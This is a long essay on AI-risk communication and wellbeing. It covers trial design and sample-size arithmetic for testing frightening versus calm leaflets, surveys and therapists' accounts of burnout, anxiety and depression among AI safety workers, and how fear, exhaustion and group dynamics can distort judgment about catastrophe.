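A randomised trial could show whether the blunt leaflet or a calmer one gets more letters sent, and how each affects its readers. The campaigner and a research team could randomly assign adults to three groups. One reads about the testing law and the risk of extinction, another reads about the same law with no mention of extinction, and a control group reads about an unrelated subject, such as recycling. The two AI leaflets should be equally long and ask for the same action. Comparing each with the control group shows whether it works, which a best-worst choice test cannot do, and comparing them with each other shows which one to print.

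The team needs several texts for each framing. Ideally, several writers would each write a blunt version and a calm one. Van der Bles and colleagues offer a good model, since they tried each way of expressing uncertainty on three subjects. They then repeated the work in a preregistered study, publishing their plan before collecting data, and ran another experiment with 1,531 people on the BBC News website.

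Participants would answer questions about the bill right after reading. At the end of the survey, everyone, including the control arm, could use a form to write to their senator, and the researchers would count the letters. The researchers should send the letters, because otherwise they would be deceiving people who had tried to take part in politics.

The researchers should measure anxiety and lost sleep before anyone reads a leaflet, then again two and six weeks later, because standard anxiety questionnaires cover the previous two weeks. The researchers should also decide in advance what score counts as severe distress.

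Participants also need protection. Kerr and colleagues used only real COVID-19 statistics to avoid misleading people during the pandemic, even though this made their results harder to interpret. An AI trial should likewise use true figures, warn people that the material may upset them, and give them someone to contact for help. If the trial excludes children, its results will not show how a fourteen-year-old would react.

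### How many people it takes

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. They also usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. For a comparison of two averages, these choices give:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and d is the standardised difference. To detect a difference half as large, researchers need four times as many people.

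Many of the outcomes that matter most are shares of people, such as the share who send a letter. If the share is p in one arm and q in the other, the formula is:

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

For a rise in severe distress from 5% to 6%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,100.

| Difference between two arms | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
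| Policy support, d = 0.3 | 174 |
| Policy support, d = 0.2 | 392 |
| Policy support, d = 0.1 | 1,568 |
| Letters sent, 2% against 3% | about 3,800 |
| Severe distress, 5% against 6% | about 8,100 |

A trial with 300 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, but would miss a difference of 0.16 about half the time. Many published experiments are no bigger. Fields (2025) randomly assigned 347 people to one of two formats for tornado warnings, which by this formula is enough to detect a difference of about 0.3. In their British experiment, Kerr and colleagues divided 2,309 participants among six groups and calculated that they could detect differences down to 0.26 with 95% power rather than 80%.

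A small trial that finds no harm therefore shows very little. Suppose 15 of 300 people in each arm are severely distressed, a rate of 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to +3.5 percentage points. If the campaigner then sent the blunt leaflet to 100,000 people, the trial would be consistent with anything from no extra cases of severe distress to 3,500.

People also drop out before the follow-up. If three in ten leave, the team has to start with about 11,600 people per arm to finish with 8,100. Those who leave may be the ones the leaflet upset most. If 1,000 people read each leaflet and 40 more drop out of the blunt arm than the calm one, the trial could miss a rise in severe distress of up to four percentage points. The researchers should compare dropout between arms and report how the result would change if everyone who left were severely distressed.

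Kerr and colleagues paid their British participants about £2 each. At that rate, a trial with three arms of 8,100 people each would cost nearly £50,000 for every round of questions, before other expenses. A small campaign could not afford this, but twenty campaigns that each tested 400 people per arm with the same distress questions could combine their results and have almost enough participants.

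### Errors that can spoil the result

Using only one text for each framing is a common error, and recruiting more readers doesn't fix it. If texts written to the same instructions vary in their effect with a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured difference between one blunt text and one calm text will typically be off by about 0.14 (0.1 × √2). That error is larger than many of the effects researchers hope to find. With eight texts of each kind, it falls to about 0.05.

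Researchers also go wrong by testing many outcomes and reporting only the ones that worked. If a leaflet does nothing and a team tests twenty unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team should name its main outcomes in advance and use a stricter threshold if there are several. With three main outcomes, dividing the 5% by three means the team needs about a third more people to detect the same effect. The team should keep the 5% threshold for the distress measure, because a stricter one would make real harm easier to overlook.

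Participants who read about AI killing everyone and are then asked about AI laws can easily guess which answer the researchers want. The team can hide the purpose by mixing in questions about housing and schools, and can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. A separate survey sent weeks later that doesn't mention the leaflet would make guessing even harder.

Treating intentions as actions is perhaps the most tempting error, because asking people what they intend to do is easy. Fields measured whether people intended to protect themselves from a simulated tornado, which was reasonable because he could not expose them to a real one. AI campaigners don't have this reason to rely on intentions, because they can test whether people who fill in a survey also send a letter.

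### Weighing the average gain against harm to a few

Even after a perfect trial, the campaigner would have to weigh benefit against harm to choose which leaflet to print. For example, if the blunt leaflet raised the share of readers who send a letter from 2% to 3%, and the share with severe distress six weeks later from 5% to 6%, giving it to 100,000 readers would produce 1,000 more letters and 1,000 more cases of severe distress.

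The harm might fall almost entirely on one group. Suppose a fifth of readers were already very anxious. The calm leaflet leaves 20% of these anxious readers and 1.25% of the others severely distressed, or 5% of all readers. If the blunt leaflet raises the rate among anxious readers to 25% and doesn't change the rate among the others, the total becomes 6%. Four-fifths of readers would be no worse off, and the average score for the whole sample would barely change.

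The team should therefore plan from the start to report results for anxious people separately. Recruiting more of them would also help, since detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 people per arm instead of 8,100. But this means deliberately showing frightening material to the people it is most likely to harm, so the team would need to check on them early and stop the study if many got worse.

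Someone who takes extinction seriously might say that no amount of distress could outweigh even a tiny reduction in the risk. She might guess that 1,000 more letters raise the law's chance of passing by one in a thousand, and that the law lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the blunt leaflet would save 0.001 × 0.000001 × 8 billion = 8 lives on average, which might well justify 1,000 cases of distress. But both probabilities are guesses, and if each could be ten times too high or too low, the average could be anywhere from 0.08 to 800 lives. The calculation also leaves out any readers the blunt leaflet turns against the cause.

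Some harms are too rare to measure in a trial. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the attack on Sam Altman's home "may have been a foreseeable consequence" of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. This is speculation about a single case, but it gives campaigners a reason, beyond any effect on the average reader, to pair every frightening message with something lawful and practical that people can do.

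The campaigner should decide before the trial how large a rise in severe distress she would accept, because she will be tempted to excuse the harm once she has seen a large gain in letters. If her limit is one percentage point and the blunt leaflet does no harm, she would need about 7,400 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger rise. If she can't run a trial that large, she should print the calm leaflet unless the blunt one clearly brings in more letters.

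## Recognising strain among people who work on AI safety

A researcher who thinks AI has a one-in-five chance of ending humanity has to live with that belief. If he sleeps badly and dreads work, he may be frightened of extinction, worn out by long hours, anxious about a contract that is about to end, or depressed. Very few studies cover people who work on AI safety. Most of the evidence comes from one small survey and from therapists, coaches and the workers themselves.

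### What the 2026 survey found

Clearer Thinking, a website that offers self-improvement tools, ran the survey in 2026. The respondents worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. The number who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Clearer Thinking's founder, Spencer Greenberg, discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on such causes.

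Greenberg's team gave people a list of psychological difficulties and asked which ones they had faced in their work. The median person chose six. Trouble switching off was the most common (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer people chose loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), relationship difficulties (28%), or fear of death (22%). About half (52%) said such difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

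The team also used questionnaires for generalised anxiety disorder and major depression, and Greenberg reported that very few people appeared to have either. This is compatible with the higher figures because someone who worries about work on Sunday evenings could fairly tick "anxiety", and the list combined depression with hopelessness, which a person can feel about AI policy without being ill. People also decided for themselves what counted as burnout. Greenberg noted that it could mean anything from low motivation to feeling too stressed to function, so the 59% probably includes many people who did not have exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness together.

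### Who answered and who did not

Clearer Thinking told potential respondents that its survey was about psychological challenges, so people who had faced them had more reason to reply. Suppose 1,000 people saw the invitation and 300 of them had burned out. If 15% of those 300 replied, but only 5% of the other 700, there would be 80 replies, 45 of them from people with burnout. A true rate of 30% would then look like 56%, close to what the survey found. The survey could also have undercounted burnout, since exhausted people may skip surveys. People who had left the work were welcome to reply, but they were less likely to see the invitation.

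Even if the 80 people were a perfectly random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the burnout figure would run from about 48% to 70%. The published results also do not separate AI safety from the other causes, though someone who watches slaughterhouse footage for a living may have quite different troubles from someone who writes tests for AI systems.

The survey gave respondents no way to record that the work had helped them. A couple of people complained about this, and one of them said the work had largely cured their hopelessness. Rodriguez (2026) reports that some people became less anxious once they started doing something about the danger.

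An earlier and larger survey, *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023), did allow for that answer. It asked people involved in effective altruism how the movement had affected their mental health. Effective altruism tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many AI safety workers come from it. Of those who answered, 36.8% said their mental health had improved, 16.4% said it had worsened and 36.0% reported no change. The most involved people were more likely to report an improvement and also more likely to report harm. People whom the movement had driven away were unlikely to take the survey, so the true balance may be less favourable.

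### What therapists and workers describe

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They described a rough sequence. New arrivals are often excited to have found something important, as Rodriguez was herself. Many then start to feel they are in a constant low-level emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to slow down. After some years, bursts of frantic work may alternate with collapse, and some people decide that nothing they do will matter. One survey respondent explained the guilt by writing that "no amount of work registers as enough". Therapists only meet people who seek treatment, so most careers in the field may not follow this course.

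The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov described six patterns among his clients in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023), using case examples that he had anonymised and altered:

- Alex, an engineer at a company trying to slow ageing, thinks AI will soon either kill everyone or cure ageing anyway. He quits, and wonders whether to bother flossing his teeth.
- Bella cannot bear not knowing whether she has one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her feel more alone.
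- Chang lives far from other AI safety researchers and has built his identity around the subject. His relatives are mildly curious about it at best.
- Dmitry, a student, neglects everything else in his life for AI safety, burns out, and becomes depressed because he can no longer work.
- Ezra applies to several AI safety organisations, gets nothing but rejections, and takes an ordinary job to pay his bills.
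- Francesca finds the arguments for extinction risk convincing, but doubts herself because many leading scientists do not.

Ivanov said that these problems were much more common among his clients in AI safety than among his other clients, though not unique to the field. A medical student and a novelist could just as well have the problems that Dmitry and Ezra have. Alex's and Bella's problems depend more directly on their beliefs about AI, although even Alex's has a precedent. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his memoirs that, after working on the atomic bomb, he saw people building a bridge and thought it pointless. Decades later he was glad that they had gone ahead.

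More recent accounts focus on isolation. Michelle Hutchinson wrote in *Feelings about the end of the world* (2026) that people in effective altruism readily discuss probabilities and threat models but say much less about how they feel, partly because they don't want to sound extreme. *Knowing too much alone* (2026), by a coach who works with AI safety staff, describes clients who try to tell a friend about their anxiety but end up lecturing on AI for twenty minutes, or whose friend immediately reassures them that somebody must have it under control. The coach acknowledges a professional interest in the problem and knows of no study that measures it.

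Other people have too little contact with anyone outside the field. A participant in a 2026 residency at Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety organisations in California, described a colleague who burned out quickly and went back towards a conventional career. The colleague already had trouble separating work from private life, and in the Bay Area people talked about AI over lunch, at home with housemates and at evening events.

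### Expecting catastrophe or insecure work

In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zsolt Kelly-Bene suggested that much of the strain among people who work on AI safety comes from long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, rather than from expecting a catastrophe. Kelly-Bene based this on a comparison of the new survey with studies of early-career academics, which a chatbot had helped to find. People in the field have a motive to blame the importance of their work instead, because that explanation is more flattering.

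The table adds figures for Australian workers in early 2026 from TELUS Health (2026), a company that sells health services to employers. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Difficulty | 2026 survey | Early-career academics | Australian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns | – |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% often had such thoughts | – |
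| Anxiety | 54% | 39.3% in one study, 17% in another | 35% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 26.5% in one study, 24% in another | 28% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24%, counting only severe loneliness | 32% |
| Considered leaving | 45%, including those who considered cutting back | 51%, over work-related mental health | – |

The questions differ too much for a precise comparison. For example, the 17% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety, which is a far stricter criterion than ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list. But the invitation to the 2026 survey mentioned psychological challenges, which should have attracted unhappy people, and the survey still found about as much depression and loneliness as TELUS Health found among ordinary workers. This is some evidence that the work is not exceptionally harmful.

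Another commenter replied that academics have obvious reasons to be miserable, including low pay, too many people with doctorates and little job security. AI safety has plenty of money by comparison. If its workers report similar or worse problems without those pressures, the burden of thinking about catastrophe may be the cause. The commenter compared this burden to the strain on people whose work exposes them to other people's trauma.

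Kelly-Bene answered that AI safety does have those pressures. One estimate, probably an undercount, put the number of full-time jobs at AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships last three to five months or less, whereas an academic on a temporary contract usually has a year or more. Of 647 people who had completed fairly advanced fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and, more recently, 4–7%. When MATS followed up 18 people from one group five months after their funding extensions ended, 17% were unemployed.

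These figures undermine the claim that AI safety lacks academia's pressures. They do not show that those pressures cause the strain, since two groups can be equally unhappy for different reasons, and Kelly-Bene did not claim that the danger plays no part. The pressures and fear of the danger may also make each other worse. Someone who believes there are five years left to prevent a disaster, and spends two months of every six applying for the next grant, has more reason than a historian to resent the applications.

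Climate scientists are a useful comparison because they also study a danger that governments have been slow to deal with. In 2021 the journal *Nature* contacted the 233 living scientists who had written a major United Nations climate report, and 92 replied. Just over 60% of them said that climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress. Even if none of those who did not reply felt that way, the figure for the whole group would be about 24%. The scientists who write these reports are mostly well established, so insecure contracts are unlikely to explain much of the distress. The survey shows that expecting a disaster can distress people who have good jobs, but it does not show that this distress leads to burnout, because *Nature* did not ask whether it affected their work or amounted to an illness.

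Some evidence points the other way. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (2025), by staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports David Moss's comparison of groups in the 2022 survey. People who prioritised long-term dangers, such as extinction, did not differ significantly from people who prioritised nearer problems, such as global poverty, in how they thought the movement had affected their mental health. If expecting catastrophe were a heavy burden, the first group should have reported worse effects. However, many respondents did not work on the danger they ranked highest, and AI was much less capable in 2022.

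Some strain may come from particular tasks. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that employers neglect the mental health of red-teamers, who try to make AI systems misbehave to find their flaws. The paper compares their work to that of content moderators and conflict photographers. A red-teamer may spend the day getting a chatbot to describe child abuse, which could upset even someone who dismisses the risk of extinction from AI.

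Finally, some people may have been unwell before they joined. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* (2019) covered 303 people in effective altruism, who reported an average of 1.68 mental illnesses each, including ones they only suspected. The results could not show whether people with mental illness were more likely to join the movement or more likely to answer the survey. Nobody seems to have compared people in the movement with others of the same age, education and nationality.

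### Data that would separate the causes

Researchers could start by giving the same questionnaires to people with permanent and temporary jobs, and asking each for their risk estimate. Suppose the results looked like this:

| Share with burnout (invented figures) | Low risk estimate | High risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 20% | 25% |
| Temporary job | 40% | 45% |

Kelly-Bene would be supported if a study found that temporary work was associated with a burnout rate 20 percentage points higher, and a high risk estimate with a rate only 5 points higher. The field is large enough for such a study. Researchers would need about 160 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between burnout rates of 30% and 45%. They would have to recruit through employers and fellowship programmes, because an open invitation would attract the same kind of volunteers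 as before.

A single survey would still not show what causes what. Burned-out people may lose permanent jobs, and depression may raise a person's risk estimate. Fellowship programmes could help by surveying every applicant before choosing whom to admit, and again a year later, including those who have left the field.

The timing of strain could also help identify its cause. If the main cause is insecure work, strain should peak before funding decisions and fall when people get longer contracts. If the main cause is the danger itself, strain should rise after events like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, even among people with permanent jobs. Engineers at the same AI companies who don't expect a catastrophe would be a good comparison group, since they work the same long hours at the same fast pace.

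### Telling worry, strain, burnout and depression apart

Workers who feel bad need guidance before those studies are finished. The table describes four conditions that people in the field often confuse. It is only a rough guide because the conditions overlap and one can lead to another. "Chronic strain" is not a formal diagnosis.

| Condition | Typical signs | Effect of time off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worry | Thoughts about AI come and go, while sleep, work and pleasures stay mostly normal | Often fades with company or a distraction |
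| Chronic strain | Weeks of feeling on edge, working late and checking the news, while still getting things done | Helps if the person can stop thinking about work |
| Burnout | Exhaustion, detachment from the work and a sense of achieving nothing | Helps for a while, but the problem often returns with the same job |
| Depression | Low mood or loss of pleasure on most days, affecting much more than work | Often does little on its own |

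Greenberg listed some early warning signs that people tend to put up with for too long: slightly less motivation than usual, waking up stressed every day, and trouble sleeping. Researchers who notice these signs early have more choices than those who wait until they can't work.

To distinguish burnout from depression, it helps to ask whether the problem extends beyond work. The World Health Organization treats burnout as a problem of working life, not a medical condition. A burned-out researcher may dread his inbox but still enjoy playing football on Saturday. If he has stopped caring about football too, depression is more likely. American psychiatrists diagnose major depression when someone has at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks. One of the five must be low mood or loss of interest, and the others include changes in sleep or appetite, exhaustion, feelings of worthlessness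 and thoughts of death.

The boundary between burnout and depression is less clear than these definitions suggest. In 2021, Renzo Bianchi and colleagues pooled 14 samples of workers and found that exhaustion, the core of burnout, was more closely linked to depressive symptoms than to detachment or feelings of ineffectiveness. Some psychologists conclude that burnout is a form of depression. People who call themselves burned out may therefore be depressed.

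### Whether hopelessness is a conclusion or a symptom

Kat Woods, who co-founded the AI safety group Nonlinear, argues that burnout and depression in the field usually come from a lack of hope, not from overwork. She has known many people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem. In the 2026 survey, 59% reported burnout but only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, so at least half of those with burnout did not report feeling hopeless. This does not support her claim that a lack of hope is the usual cause, though she may well be right about the people who do feel hopeless.

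She suggests two questions for working out whether hopelessness is making someone depressed or depression is making them hopeless. The first is whether they feel hopeless about other things too. A researcher who thinks his AI project will fail but is looking forward to his sister's wedding may have judged the project correctly. If he also expects to fail at cooking, dating and learning Spanish, the hopelessness is more likely to be a symptom of depression.

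Her second question is whether his pessimism about AI and his depression have come and gone together. If he has thought for six years that AI safety would probably fail, and felt well for five of them, then his view of AI probably did not cause this year's depression. He should look for something else that changed, such as a divorce or a new manager. Likewise, if he was once depressed while optimistic about AI, his mood and his view of AI may be largely unrelated.

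The first question can mislead people who expect the world to end soon. Ivanov's Alex doubts the value of investing and exercising because he believes AI will soon make both irrelevant, and he might reason that way without being depressed. Asking him about something he could enjoy before any plausible catastrophe, such as dinner with a friend on Friday, would reveal more. If he expects to get nothing out of that either, his forecast about AI cannot explain why. Depressed people often predict that they will not enjoy things, but Greenberg notes that they usually enjoy them more than they predicted.

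A person can also be depressed and right that their project is failing. Being right is no reason to leave the depression untreated, even though treatment would not rescue the project.

### When to see a clinician

Anyone whose low mood or loss of interest has lasted two weeks should see a doctor or therapist. So should anyone whose worry or poor sleep keeps disrupting work, relationships or everyday tasks, even if they think the worry is justified. They do not need to know first whether the cause is AI, their contract or something else. A doctor can also check for physical causes of exhaustion, such as anaemia, thyroid disease and sleep apnoea, which a researcher who already has other explanations might never consider.

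Doctors commonly assess people further if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. But a person who scores 7 and is struggling also has good reason to ask for help.

Believing that AI may cause human extinction is not a sign of psychosis, since many well-informed people believe it. A clinician would be much more concerned about someone who thinks an AI system is sending them secret messages, or who has barely slept for four nights, feels full of energy and is certain that they alone have been chosen to save humanity. That person needs urgent care, as does anyone who is thinking about suicide, planning to hurt someone or no longer eating. In the United States, people in crisis can call, text or chat with the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline (WBUR, *Our mental health in the hands of AI*, 2025). If someone is in immediate danger, they or the people with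 them should call the emergency services.

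## Keeping judgment sound while expecting catastrophe

A researcher can be well enough to work and still misjudge the danger he works on. If fear pushes his risk estimate too high, he may needlessly give up a degree or a pension. He may also miss signs that the danger has grown if he learns to ignore his alarm. He can't wait for the outcome before correcting his estimate, so he has to pay attention to how he forms it and what makes him change it.

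### Fear, threat and exhaustion

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. The same was true when the researchers induced fear or anger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans who were mainly angry rated the risk of further attacks lower than those who were mainly afraid, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

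Neither study shows which group was more accurate. Fury at AI executives could lead a researcher to underestimate the danger as easily as fear could lead them to overestimate it.

Fear can also spread to unrelated risks. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported that people who had read about one tragic death gave higher estimates for many other causes of death, including ones unlike it. As a rough check for this effect, the researcher can estimate the risk of nuclear war again after a frightening week of AI news. If that estimate has gone up although nothing has happened between the nuclear powers, his mood is probably affecting his estimates of both nuclear and AI risk.

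A threat can also make people stop looking for options too early. In an experiment published in 1987, Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems and told some of them they might receive electric shocks. Those students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. Fearing a shock for a few minutes differs from expecting catastrophe for years, but a frightened team could make the same mistake by choosing between two plans when a third was available.

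Exhausted people often don't notice how impaired they are. In a 2003 study, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, the participants did about as badly on attention tests as people who had gone a whole night or more without sleep, but they felt only slightly sleepy. In 2022, Hanna Gavelin and colleagues pooled studies of clinical burnout and found that patients scored roughly a third to half a standard deviation below healthy people on tests of attention, memory and planning. These comparisons cannot show that burnout caused the whole gap, but a burned-out researcher has reason to ask someone else to check an important calculation.

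### How a group can reward the gravest view

People who lean the same way tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of liberals in one Colorado city and conservatives in another to discuss climate change and two other political issues. Most groups ended up with more extreme views and less internal disagreement than they had at the start. People in such a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and some want to look at least as committed as everyone else.

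AI safety may have its own version of this. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, lumps very different outcomes together and has become a social test. Another LessWrong user described friends who proclaim the end of the world whenever a company releases a new model and compete over who is most worried because worry makes them look clever.

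These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured how common such competition is. Social pressure can also discourage people from sharing high estimates. An engineer at an AI company may keep quiet about a 40% estimate because his colleagues would think him hysterical, or because he would then have to explain why he works there. A team can reduce both pressures by having everyone write down an estimate privately before anyone speaks.

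### Whether depressed people see more accurately

A despairing researcher might answer that his mood has improved his judgment by removing his illusions. Psychologists call this idea depressive realism. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button, then judge how much control they had over a green light. When the button made no difference, students who were not depressed sometimes thought they had some control, while depressed students judged more accurately.

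Later researchers found at most a small effect. In 2012 Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found an average difference of 0.07 standard deviations in favour of depressive realism. Depressed and non-depressed participants were both too optimistic on average, though the depressed participants were somewhat less so. The effect was more likely to appear in studies without an objective standard of accuracy, and those studies are the least able to show that anyone was realistic.

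In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the button task with an online sample and a student sample. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in the online sample, while symptoms did not predict any particular bias among the students. Researchers disagree about whether their study was close enough to the 1979 experiment to count as a direct replication.

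Some studies do find the effect. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* (2018), people with few depressive symptoms rated their control at 14.9 on average when the right answer was 0, while people with more symptoms rated it at 1.2. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

Even where the effect is real, it may arise because depressed people do less, rather than because they see more clearly. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* attributes it partly to how often people press the button. If the light comes on in three-quarters of 40 rounds whatever anyone does, someone who presses 36 times will see the light follow a press about 27 times, and may well conclude that the button works. Someone who presses 12 times will see this about 9 times. The second person has had fewer chances to be misled, so a more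 accurate answer here is no reason to trust his judgment on other matters.

On other tasks, depressed people are often too pessimistic. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* (2019) cites experiments in which depressed patients were about twice as likely as healthy people to say they had done worse than chance. In *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* (2022), participants estimated how likely others were to choose them as teammates. Those with more depressive symptoms started with lower expectations, and how often others actually chose them did not explain the gap.

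None of these tasks resembles estimating the chance of human extinction. They don't justify a depressed researcher in treating his despair as insight, or his colleagues in dismissing his arguments because he is depressed.

### Salamon on common sense and emergencies

Several people in AI safety have written about losing their judgment, or watching others lose it. Their essays, which are testimony and argument, describe experiences that laboratory tasks don't capture, but the essays can't show how common those experiences are.

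Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills and has close ties to AI safety. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she distinguishes problems that put people in closer touch with the world from problems that teach them not to notice parts of it. A child who whittles a stick, for example, learns about wood. As a maths tutor, however, Salamon found that she had unconsciously learned to prompt her students to act as if her explanations made sense. This made the lessons go smoothly but hid from her what the students had not understood.

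A researcher may ask how to measure a model's dangerous abilities when his real aim is to stop feeling guilty. If so, he may learn to fill every evening with work and never check whether the work is useful.

Salamon had talked with a few hundred people who were starting to take seriously the idea that AI could transform or end the world. She guessed that this often disrupted their lives more than losing a childhood religion would. Some no longer felt entitled to rest, or agonised over whether to buy a cup of cocoa. Others went to the beach only because their plan for avoiding burnout required it. She wanted to help people keep their common sense and ordinary decency while they took in the idea.

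Readers offered other explanations. One thought the arguments about AI had worsened his existing feelings of worthlessness, and that he would have suffered less without them. Another said the change was more like gaining a religion than losing one, because a new overriding purpose makes everything else seem worth sacrificing. A third reported his disorientation had passed and left him more competent, more honest and closer to his friends.

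Salamon also raised a difficulty she could not resolve. A gut feeling that an argument is too strange to act on can protect someone from clever nonsense, but it can also stop him from accepting something true. If he trains himself to override the feeling, he loses that protection.

In a 2022 post about emergencies, she argued that what people should give up depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do about it. Someone whose kitchen is on fire should skip lunch. Someone who faces a danger lasting ten years should keep eating, exercising and seeing friends, because the harm from neglecting these things builds up. And if nobody yet knows how to remove the danger, people need time to follow their curiosity without an immediate purpose. Keinan's experiment gives this last point some support, since the threatened students were the ones who stopped exploring their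 options. The argument is harder to apply for someone who expects only two years, though that person still needs proper sleep.

### Valentine on fear as a drug

Another CFAR co-founder, who writes as Valentine, says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In *Here's the exit* (2022), he argued that many people who worry about AI have the same habit. Thoughts of catastrophe, he wrote, distract them from an older emotional pain and keep their bodies ready for an emergency that never arrives. He urged them to "get sober" by facing the pain. In the discussion that followed, he said he saw basically no point in someone working on AI risk until they had dealt with this habit, or could at least stop it from directing their actions.

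Some readers recognised themselves in the essay. Others said they had never felt this way and still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, so the habit cannot be the only reason people believe it. One critic objected to the all-or-nothing advice, arguing that people have done most of the important work in history while coming to terms with their emotions. Another complained that someone could use the essay's argument against any cause and dismiss every objection as a symptom of addiction.

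One reader knew two people who were in a similar spiral about the environment. In the reader's view, both had anxiety or something like it, and blaming their distress on the planet kept them from getting help. This is the most useful version of Valentine's point because it doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. Someone whose past makes them see danger everywhere may still be right about a particular danger, so they should ask a person without that history to check.

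### Yudkowsky on dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The date and title were partly a joke, but he had said much the same thing on other days, according to Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was close to zero. Some people who believe this give up, and others keep going by persuading themselves that an implausible plan will work. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents his proposal as a remedy for giving up.

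Yudkowsky suggested that people aim for dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival:

log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Doubling the odds of survival adds one unit of dignity, whatever the starting point. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% earns as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%. But the second change adds about 17 times as much to the chance that humanity survives, so units of dignity are a poor way to compare the benefits of projects that start from different estimates. The units are meant to let people with very little hope see their work as progress.

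Yudkowsky also warned against assuming away bad news. A researcher whose plan needs companies to cooperate might reason that everyone will die if they don't, so he may as well assume they will. Then he does the same with the next obstacle. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. Yudkowsky thought people could make at most one such assumption, and that they usually lost track of how many they had made. He added that desperate schemes that break ordinary ethical rules generally do harm and fail.

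Many readers found the essay demoralising, and one said it had brought them to tears. Ladish agreed with most of its advice but thought that a slogan about dying would sap people's will to work. He wrote that a leading researcher had told him of losing motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail. Ladish preferred an idea from the card game Magic. A player who is losing badly looks for "outs", the unlikely draws that could still win the game, and plays to be ready for them.

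Critics answered that a card player can count his outs, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who believes he has found the only way may take desperate measures that ruin other ways he never noticed. Ladish thought people drawn to destructive plans tended to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example is not very reassuring, because the cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

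Nobody has tested whether either slogan improves motivation or judgment. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues sensibly advised people to try both and keep whichever helps. The warning about piling up convenient assumptions is useful with either slogan.

### Whether a high estimate is a sign of poor judgment

Some people will suspect that anyone who puts the risk at 30% has lost their judgment. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some evidence on this. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The table combines their original forecasts, from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, with a later result from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both by the Forecasting Research Institute.

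| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, from any cause (median) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction by 2100, from any cause (median) | 6% | 1% |
| Average probability given to the AI progress that then happened | 24.6% | 9.7% |

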